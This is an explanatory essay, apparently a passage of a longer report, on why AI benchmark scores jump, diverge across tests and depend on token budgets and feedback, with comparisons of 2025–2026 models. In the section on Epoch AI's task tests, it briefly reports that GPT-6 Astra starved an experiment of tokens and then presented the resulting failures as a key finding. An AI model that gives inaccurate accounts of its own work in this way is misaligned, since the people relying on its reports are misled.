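The runs near zero had failed to learn the multiple-choice format, so they did not give valid answers. Following that format is a fairly shallow skill, and resetting part of a trained model differs from training a new one. Still, the experiment shows how a score on a knowledge test can jump because a model has learned the answer format, even if it has gained no knowledge.

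### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from loss

Loss falls predictably as models grow, but it often helps little in forecasting scores on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explain why by tracing how a score is calculated. The model assigns a probability to the text of each option. The test software rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent, picks the option with the highest, and gives a point if that option is correct. The point therefore depends partly on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct option does not measure.

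Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2 per cent and the most likely wrong option 1 per cent, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives the same two options 4 and 5 per cent. Its loss on the correct option is lower, but it gets the question wrong.

The 2024 paper measured the effect in five families of models on a dozen benchmarks. For each question, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' results and training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions when they used the log probability of the correct option. The share fell to 40 per cent when they rescaled that probability among the answer options, and converting the result to right or wrong lowered the correlations further. The Brier score had removed jumps in the 2023 paper but did not restore the correlations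 here, which shows that a metric can smooth a curve without making it predictable.

Averaging over many questions does not solve the problem either. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the correct option, so the changes need not cancel out. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest modelling the wrong options too. As compute increases, the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but for a given probability of the correct option, the probabilities of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude.

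### How often loss predicts scores

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them (39 per cent), scores followed a simple trend as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

Some of this irregularity came from how the studies were set up. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in another. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. Changing the text used to measure loss could also reverse which training data looked better. The 39 per cent figure therefore describes current practice, and Lourie and colleagues expect that better methods may raise it.

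Later researchers report more success in predicting accuracy. The usual method first predicts an intermediate quantity, such as the log probability of the correct answer, and then converts it into accuracy. Krajewski and colleagues instead predict accuracy directly with their two-number formula. Its basic form assumes a fixed ratio of training text to parameters, and they extended it to other ratios. But they left out runs with accuracy close to chance, where a jump would begin, so their results provide little evidence about whether jumps are predictable.

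*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed curve with a neural network that predicts accuracy from the accuracy so far and the losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its predictions had an average error of 2.0 per cent, compared with 3.6 per cent for logistic curves, and it also worked for model families absent from its training data. The method needs part of a trend to predict the rest, and it could still miss a few large jumps even though its average error is small.

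*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two other methods that address the flat start itself. PassUntil samples answers to a question until one is right, so it can measure very small chances of success in small models. The other method trains small models further on the task, so the jump comes at a smaller size, and extrapolates from there.

Loss itself can look erratic in small experiments. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not find a reliable relation between size and loss, but with 256 they found an accurate one. To link loss to scores, they rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same abilities if their pretraining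 data is the same. Frontier models from different companies do not meet that condition, and new training methods applied after pretraining can also raise their scores, so pretraining loss alone cannot explain the jumps between them.

### A score that falls while loss improves

Accuracy can even fall while loss improves. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". At successive points in training, they checked whether a model assigned a higher probability to the correct name than to the other one. For Pythia 160M, a research model with 160 million parameters, accuracy started near the chance level of 50 per cent, fell to 31.7 per cent at step 2,000, and later rose to nearly 100 per cent. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the model's loss on a sample of ordinary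 text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.68.

The dip recurred in all nine further training runs examined, with an average low of 27.7 per cent. It also appeared in models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. The average gap between the model's raw scores for the two names, a continuous measure, reversed in the same way, so the scoring rule did not cause the dip.

Dahiya and Blondin traced the dip to attention heads, the components of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another. Some heads copy names from earlier in the sentence, and at this stage they favour John, the name that appears twice. Another head later begins to lower the probability of the repeated name, but the copying develops first, and for a while too little counteracts it. When the researchers replaced the output of the copying heads with an average from other sentences, the model's output shifted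 towards the correct name. Putting the later version of the other head into the early model produced 35 to 68 per cent of the improvement that came from the rest of training.

In the published Pythia models, the low point comes within the first 3,000 of 143,000 training steps, so a dip like this would be over long before a company released a model. Still, it shows that a model can get worse at one task while its loss falls, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and sentences like these are a tiny part of it.

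### Which explanation fits which jump

The scoring argument best explains jumps on tasks with long exact answers, such as the arithmetic problems of 2022, where partial credit or extra questions reveal steady progress. It does not explain the threshold at a loss of 2.2, the split between training runs or the dip in Pythia, because all three remained under continuous measures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, also concludes that the choice of metric explains some jumps but not others. Researchers do not yet know which changes in behaviour reflect a new internal mechanism.

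*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a claimed jump as more credible if it persists under other metrics and prompts and when easy and hard items are scored separately, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it. Outsiders can run some of these checks on a frontier model by rescoring its answers or adding questions, but they cannot repeat its training run 80 times. So even if a jump survives rescoring, they cannot tell from a single release whether any model of that size and training would have gained the skill or whether this run happened to be one of the successful ones.

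## Why different benchmarks move at different speeds

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, even when the subjects have little in common. Epoch AI compared the order of models on 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different categories, such as a coding test and a mathematics test.

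Part of this agreement arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that almost any test will rank models so far apart in a similar order. Suppose coding skill and legal skill both grow by one unit a year, and each model also deviates from the trend in each subject by a random amount, typically 0.3 units. Even if the two deviations are unrelated, the two skills have a correlation of 0.96 among models released over five years. The correlation falls to 0.48 among models from a single year and 0.19 among models from a single half-year. Two tests can therefore rank models similarly over many years but differ on which of today's models is best.

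### General capability and "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to separate the common trend from the departures. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then another sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. Many models lacked scores on many of the tests, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from the five most similar cases. This may exaggerate the common trend somewhat, since these estimates leave out whatever is peculiar to the model.

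The first component captured about half the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4 among the benchmarks that count most, so Epoch AI calls it general capability. The second component was much smaller, and Epoch AI judged it borderline significant after comparing it with the components of random data of the same shape. All the later components looked like noise.

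A model has a high value on this second component if it is good at operating computers and office tasks but relatively bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the component is called "Claudiness". The newest of these models date from 2025, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

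A single dominant component can arise in two ways. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks, so a company that raises it improves everything at once. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and companies pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as mild evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Testing models on an unusual skill they weren't trained for would be more informative, but outsiders haven't seen the training data, so they don't know which skills are unusual for a given model.

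### When the gap is mostly difficulty

Two benchmarks can also move at different speeds because the best models are at different points on the benchmarks' S-curves. The Remote Labor Index tests whether models can complete economically valuable online projects, including architecture, animation and audio work. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best score rose from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 16.1 per cent in July 2026, or about 1.5 points a month. The best FrontierMath score rose by almost 8 points a month in the first half of 2026, five times as fast.

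In log-odds, scores rose by about 0.22 a month on the Remote Labor Index and 0.38 on FrontierMath, so FrontierMath moved less than twice as fast. Even that difference may not mean that mathematical ability grew faster. The gain in log-odds equals the gain in ability multiplied by the benchmark's slope, and the Remote Labor Index probably has a gentle slope because its projects are so varied. Part of FrontierMath's rise also came from correcting faulty problems. The causes below are needed only to explain the differences that remain after accounting for difficulty and slope.

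### Tasks that a program can check

Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every attempt, and a program can easily grade mathematics and code by comparing an answer with the key or running a set of tests. Choosing a promising research direction is harder to grade, because people may disagree about the choice and its results may take months to appear. Companies can use human judges or another model as the grader, but unreliable grades weaken the training.

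Suppose 5 per cent of a model's attempts at a task are good. An exact checker passes only those, but a less reliable grader might pass 70 per cent of the good attempts and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Only 11 per cent of the attempts it passed would then be good, so training would mostly reinforce bad work. Lee notes that most benchmarks, too, consist of well-defined tasks whose answers are easy to verify. The tasks that are easiest to turn into a benchmark are therefore often the ones on which training works best, so average benchmark scores probably overstate how fast models improve at other tasks.

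In November 2026 METR published an update that included work that is harder to grade. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

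Ease of checking does not explain every difference. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract reasoning. On OSWorld 2.0, where models operate a computer, OpenAI reports 72.6 per cent, compared with 65.7 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Programs can grade many computer tasks too, but these tasks are long. Each takes Astra roughly 40 minutes in OpenAI's simulations, and a single grade for a long attempt gives a training procedure little information about which step went wrong.

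### What each company trains for

Companies choose different skills to work on, so any formula that rates each model on a single ability will mispredict some scores. Ho and colleagues used such a formula to predict every score, then looked at where the predictions failed. The predictions accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40.

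On SWE-bench Verified, one of the exceptions, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than the formula predicted and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks that combine text with images. The result fits with Claudiness but adds less support than an independent result would, because both analyses use Epoch AI's collection of scores.

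The leading models of autumn 2026 also had different strengths. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists nearly equal scores for the two models, 82.2 and 83.4, on LiveBench, a test of general skills. But Astra led by 12 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research tasks, and trailed by almost 8 on Humanity's Last Exam.

A gap of a few points does not always reflect a difference between models. Journal du Net reports that Astra scored 64.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science, while Hindustan Times reports 68.1 per cent for the same model and version of the test. The difference presumably comes from how the test was run.

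A weakness can also disappear quickly. On AutomationBench, the test of business workflows, Fable 5.1 scored 10 points below Astra in September. Fable 5.2 scored 10 points above it in November, a gain of 20 points in two months. Targeted training or a single new skill that many of the tasks require could produce such a gain.

### Skills that many items share

Benchmarks often contain many items that depend on the same skill, and a model that learns it can start solving many of those items at once. Suppose a robotics test has 100 tasks, 60 of which require coordinating two arms. A model that cannot do this, but succeeds on 60 per cent of the other 40 tasks, scores 24. If it learns to coordinate the arms and then succeeds on 60 per cent of all the tasks, its score rises to 60.

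That 36-point jump is about the size of Fable 5.2's gain on RoboDojo. Hindustan Times reports that the model became much better at controlling robots even on tasks it wasn't explicitly trained for, as one would expect if it had improved at a skill that many tasks require. But a moderate improvement on every task could produce the same total. Results for individual tasks would help distinguish these explanations, since gains from one skill should be concentrated in the tasks that need it.

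Shared skills also make a benchmark less informative than its size suggests. Item response theory usually assumes that success on one item is independent of success on another for a model of given ability. If 60 items all depend on one missing skill, they behave more like one large item than 60 separate measurements. The score then moves in bigger steps than it would on a test of the same size with more varied tasks.

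### People as a test of the single scale

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call a model jagged if it performs at expert level on many hard tasks but fails at some tasks that most people find simple. Since people have different strengths and weaknesses from models, adding human scores to an index is a stricter test of whether one dimension is enough to describe performance.

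A skilled person from outside the field scores about 22 per cent on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, slightly below chance, while the best model in one 2026 comparison scored 94.6 per cent. On abstract puzzles such as the original ARC-AGI, most people are nearly perfect and many models do badly. A single scale on which higher ability always means a higher expected score cannot represent both results, because the person would have to rank above the model on the basis of the puzzles and below it on the basis of the science questions.

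Researchers tried to solve this with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that gives each test-taker four abilities. Alongside the models, they included nine groups of people, from average humans to committees of experts. Leaving out the guessing floor, the expected score is

score = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D).

C₁ to C₄ are the four abilities, and the positive weights a₁ to a₄ measure how much the benchmark draws on each. D is the level that the weighted sum must reach for a score halfway up the curve. Because the abilities are added together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The researchers named the abilities based on the benchmarks that depend most on each one: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (working through long tasks), and legacy question answering.

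The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single scale did. But the scores cover only 6 per cent of possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that new releases in a model family tend to improve. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The result is strong evidence that people and models do not fit on one scale, but weaker evidence that there are exactly four abilities, or that models need as many when compared only with each other.

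The gaps between abilities can also close fast. At the end of August 2026, the researchers' main forecast was that models would reach expert level in fluid intelligence by spring 2027. In September, according to Journal du Net, GPT-6 Astra scored 95 per cent and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 90 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks used to define that ability. GPT-5.2 had scored 52.9 per cent in December 2025.

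### Success rates in OpenAI's research

Progress on benchmarks also differs from progress on ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks for the company's staff without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

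The averages combine very different success rates for different kinds of work. Agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for broader categories from August to October, with 69 per cent for communication, 58 per cent for analysis and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure.

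This order is surprising if coding is what models do best. One possible reason is that a coding benchmark supplies a clear task and tests, whereas code for a company's internal systems has to fit software that many people maintain and change. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can still contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. The kinds of work may also differ in length and difficulty, so the figures do not show that monitoring is an easier skill in itself.

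Part of the rise since March may also come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate, rather than from a gain in ability. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports this warning from OpenAI. Suppose that agents did only two kinds of work, succeeding at 79 per cent of the easier tasks and 25 per cent of the harder ones. If the easier kind grew from a fifth of the tasks to half, the overall success rate would rise from 36 to 52 per cent without any change in the agents. Researchers who trust a better model may also give it harder tasks, which would make the gain in ability look smaller than it is.

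### Epoch AI's own work as a test

A fixed set of work tasks avoids the problem that people change what they delegate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics. A model's score is the share of the requirements for human employees that its work meets, and 100 per cent means that Epoch AI could hand over the task. In October the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

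Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work, because the missing requirements tend to be the hard ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial experiment on other models, it allowed them too few tokens, and 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgement. The test's average is biased because it leaves out some of the work that models can already do. For example, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it.

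In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. Again, no model met the employee standard, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a model can lead on a broad set of benchmarks and still produce work that an employer would not accept.

Benchmarks that give partial credit can still rank models that fall short of that standard. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, OpenAI puts GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113. Astra was also among the models that fell short on Epoch AI's tasks, so its lead does not mean it can do professional work unaided.

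Benchmarks built from tasks with economic value resemble real jobs more closely than other benchmarks do, but they still differ from those jobs. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews three such benchmarks, including the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham expect higher scores to go along with greater usefulness. But they argue that even a high score would not mean that a model could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

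### Do benchmarks overstate working ability?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of task that AI can handle at work. Using figures from the companies, Naam estimates that the time horizon at 80 per cent success is about 9 minutes for work inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR's time horizons, at the same success rate, are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

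Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. This claim is the more important one because it affects whether the delay is stable. A 33-fold gap is a constant delay of about 20 months if task lengths on both measures double every four months, but the delay lengthens if the horizon at work grows more slowly.

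METR itself has listed reasons to expect a gap between performance on its original test tasks and performance on real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's description of how the tasks differed. A program could score all of the test tasks, and none involved other agents. Few required careful use of a limited resource, and few carried a heavy penalty for a single mistake.

Similar rapid growth across many measures is a common reply to Naam, but it does little to answer the argument, because measures that rely on benchmark tasks could share the same bias. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* quotes a critic who cites three such measures, METR's time horizons, the Epoch Capabilities Index and RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills.

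The strongest reply is that a gap exists but its size and growth are both in doubt. METR bases its task lengths on the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast. If the estimates for OpenAI's tasks assume a specialist, that difference could account for up to a factor of 10, leaving a gap of about 3 instead of 33.

How much the gap grows depends heavily on the choice of 80 per cent. We can make a rough calculation from OpenAI's published success rates if we assume that the log-odds of success fall by the same amount whenever task length doubles, and that typical lengths for the two groups of tasks are 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

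| Success rate | Horizon implied for March | Horizon implied for October |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 per cent horizon doubles about every five months, close to the four months that Newsroom America reports for METR's original chart. The 80 per cent horizon hardly changes, as Naam says. It is also less certain, because estimating it means extrapolating to tasks about a tenth as long as those in the data. Changes in what researchers delegate could affect both estimates.

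The 80 per cent horizon can grow slowly because of failures that have little to do with task length. If 15 per cent of requests fail because they are ambiguous or a tool breaks, an agent must succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall. Naam adjusts for such failures and finds that the main conclusions still hold, but the size of the adjustment is uncertain.

Naam's case is therefore stronger on how well agents can work now than on how fast they are improving. For someone who checks every result, the 50 per cent horizon may be a reasonable guide to an agent's usefulness. A company that wants agents to work unsupervised needs a success rate well above 80 per cent, and by that standard progress appears much slower in OpenAI's figures than on the benchmarks.

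## How the test-time budget changes the score

A benchmark score depends on the test procedure as well as the model. The procedure sets how many tokens the model may use, which tools it has, how many answers it may submit and whether it learns that an answer was wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on bookkeeping tasks with token budgets of 1 to 50 dollars per task. Claude Fable 5, whose tokens are expensive, scored 11.8 per cent at 1 dollar and 55.2 per cent at 50 dollars. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2 and 51.9 per cent. Muse Spark led Claude Fable 5 by 35 points on the smallest budget but trailed it by 3 on the largest.

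Rankings can also change with token limits. *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) compares four small models on three benchmarks at seven budgets between 64 and 4,096 tokens. On all three, the best model depends on the budget.

### Score curves over tokens

A score curve gives the score at every budget up to some limit. If a test consists of N runs, and n(t) of them have produced a correct answer by the time the model has used t tokens, the curve is

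S(t) = n(t) / N.

Plots of benchmark score against tokens used at test time usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis. A straight line on such a plot means that each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of tokens by a constant factor, such as ten. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about OpenAI's early charts.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains these straight lines by looking at single tasks. As the token budget grows, a model's chance of solving one task follows an S-shaped curve that rises within a fairly narrow range of budgets. The overall curve depends on the spread of the tasks' token requirements, just as a score over time depends on the spread of their difficulty. A gap in the token requirements therefore produces a flat stretch in the overall curve.

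Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compared token use with human working time on hacking and programming tasks. It found that agents need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

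A model that runs out of tokens may give no valid answer, which the test counts as a failure. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports raising one model's output limit from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens. In the main setting, invalid answers became much rarer and the overall score rose. Accuracy among the valid answers hardly changed, so the lower score at 20,000 tokens was mostly due to unfinished answers.

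### Two models that tie at a small budget

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. Forty are short and take 50,000 tokens each, 30 are medium and take 500,000, and 30 are long and take 5 million. An old model can solve all the short tasks, 10 of the medium ones and none of the long ones. A new model can solve all the short tasks, 25 medium ones and 20 long ones.

| Token budget | Old model (%) | New model (%) | Difference (points) |
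|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 400,000 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1 million | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| 10 million | 50 | 85 | 35 |

At 100,000 tokens, the new model appears no better than the old one. A careful tester might quadruple the budget, see both scores stay at 40 and wrongly conclude that more tokens do not help. Both models would score higher with a slightly larger budget, because the medium tasks need just over the number of tokens the limit allows.

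If the tester later raises the budget to 10 million and runs only the new model, the charted score jumps from 40 to 85. The old model scores 50 on the larger budget, so 10 points of the gain could be attributed to the budget and 35 to the model. But the new model also scored 40 on the old budget, so all 45 points could be attributed to the budget. Both splits are valid because the new model's advantage is on tasks that need a large budget, which means 35 of the 45 points require both changes.

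### Seven benchmarks at large budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study led by AISI, provides the broadest measurements. It covers 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026, all older than today's frontier models. The study tested six of them, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks. It also includes earlier AISI results for ten models on 71 hacking challenges and for five models on The Last Ones.

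For the five main benchmarks, each model made ten runs per task, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. When the text of a run grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. Budgets ranged from 5 to 30 million tokens on these benchmarks and from 50 to 100 million on the hacking tests. McFadyen and colleagues describe these budgets as one to three orders of magnitude above published defaults.

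The table shows their average gains from the typical budget to the large one, with both feedback conditions combined. Where published budgets vary, the typical budget is the highest of them. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Large budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
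| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

The uncertainties on the two largest gains are nearly as large as the gains. The FrontierMath sample also had only 12 problems, all public, so one problem is worth 8.3 points and the average gain equals about one and a half problems.

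The gains on Terminal-Bench, where models work in a computer's command line, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, are small partly because the budget less than doubled from its starting point on both tests. Per tenfold increase in budget, Terminal-Bench gains almost as much as FrontierMath, although extrapolating from such a small increase is risky. AISI's own summary starts at 1 million tokens and reports that going to 10 million raised performance on the two software tests by about 25 per cent. A leaderboard with a low token limit on either test would therefore considerably understate performance.

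HealthBench, which tests medical answers, shows the clearest case of a flat curve: scores rose 0.3 points when the test-time budget increased 625-fold. The models had no tools on this test, and McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most where a model can search, use tools or check its own work. They also say that their software or the grading may have hidden some improvement.

### Plateaus caused by test limits

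McFadyen and colleagues call a model's curve flat at the token limit if, over the last doubling of tokens, its score rises at a rate of less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the hacking challenges at 50 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models flattened early, while the later ones generally kept improving. A token budget set where older models stop improving can therefore be too small for newer ones.

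A curve can also flatten for opposite reasons. On The Last Ones, the scores of both the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, levelled off. Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability at a low score, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

A test may also stop a model after a number of turns or a period of time, and the resulting plateau looks the same on a chart as one caused by a token limit. Readers often cannot check whether a limit caused a plateau, because 42 of the 61 published sources the researchers reviewed gave no token budget, and 47 gave no time limit.

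To save tokens, the study's software also ended a run when the model had submitted equivalent answers three or more times in a row. This rule ended at least 92 per cent of the runs without feedback on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Raising the token limit could not have helped those runs, so the flat curves partly reflect the rule. Still, a model that keeps repeating an answer probably would not have found a better one if the run had continued. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, 34 per cent of runs without feedback used up all their tokens.

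Token limits also affect how fast models appear to improve. On AISI's hacking challenges, the best models' estimated time horizon at 80 per cent success rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend is about 60 per cent steeper with the larger budget, because newer models gain more from the extra tokens.

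### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can have a higher score curve because of greater reach, reliability, or efficiency, which McFadyen and colleagues estimate separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, a threshold that excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs when it succeeds.

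At a large budget, the score is roughly the share of tasks within a model's reach multiplied by its success rate on them. A model with half the tasks within reach and a 60 per cent success rate scores about 30. Extending its reach to 60 per cent of the tasks raises the score to 36 if the success rate stays the same, while raising the success rate to 80 per cent instead gives 40. Greater efficiency lets a model reach the same score on a smaller budget. If the old model in the invented example needed a tenth as many tokens, it would score 50 instead of 40 on the smallest budget, but still 50 on the largest.

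The next table shows the change between the oldest and newest model tested on each benchmark, for tasks of average difficulty, calculated from McFadyen and colleagues' estimates.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Hacking challenges | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | +25 | +15 | −33% |
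| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks and reliability on five. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the hacking challenges, both improved most on the harder tasks. Efficiency improved on four, but newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens and can hide savings. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks within reach of every model. The savings on those four benchmarks remained. (FrontierMath had too few shared tasks for this check.)

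A low budget can hide a new model's progress. The tasks it can solve that earlier models couldn't tend to be hard and long, so they add nothing to its score until the budget is large enough. Greater efficiency, by contrast, shows up most clearly when tokens are scarce.

### Feedback and repeated attempts

In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct and stopped after the first correct one. With this feedback, a model that has narrowed a question down to three candidates can try all three and is certain to score. Ordinary users seldom have the answer key, so they get the model's first choice, which may well be wrong. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam because a model that kept guessing would eventually hit the right option.

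On the remaining questions, repeated attempts raised the score from first answers by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether a run eventually succeeded.

Even without feedback, the scoring was lenient, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was correct. A model could give the right answer, replace it with a wrong one and still get credit. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. They did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it.

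Scores based on several independent attempts can also overstate what a user would get. On Humanity's Last Exam, dividing the token budget among ten separate runs and counting a question as solved if any run succeeded raised the average score from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent. A user would benefit only if they could recognise the right answer among the ten. Programmers often can by running the code, and a proof checker can verify answers in formal mathematics. In those settings, a score with feedback may be close to what a user can obtain, but for medical questions it is not.

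### Does a large budget measure spending?

If more tokens keep raising the score, a company can improve its result by paying for them. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, an early programming system. Using the same model throughout, its accuracy rose from close to zero with one attempt to over 15 per cent with 1,000 retries and over 30 per cent with a million.

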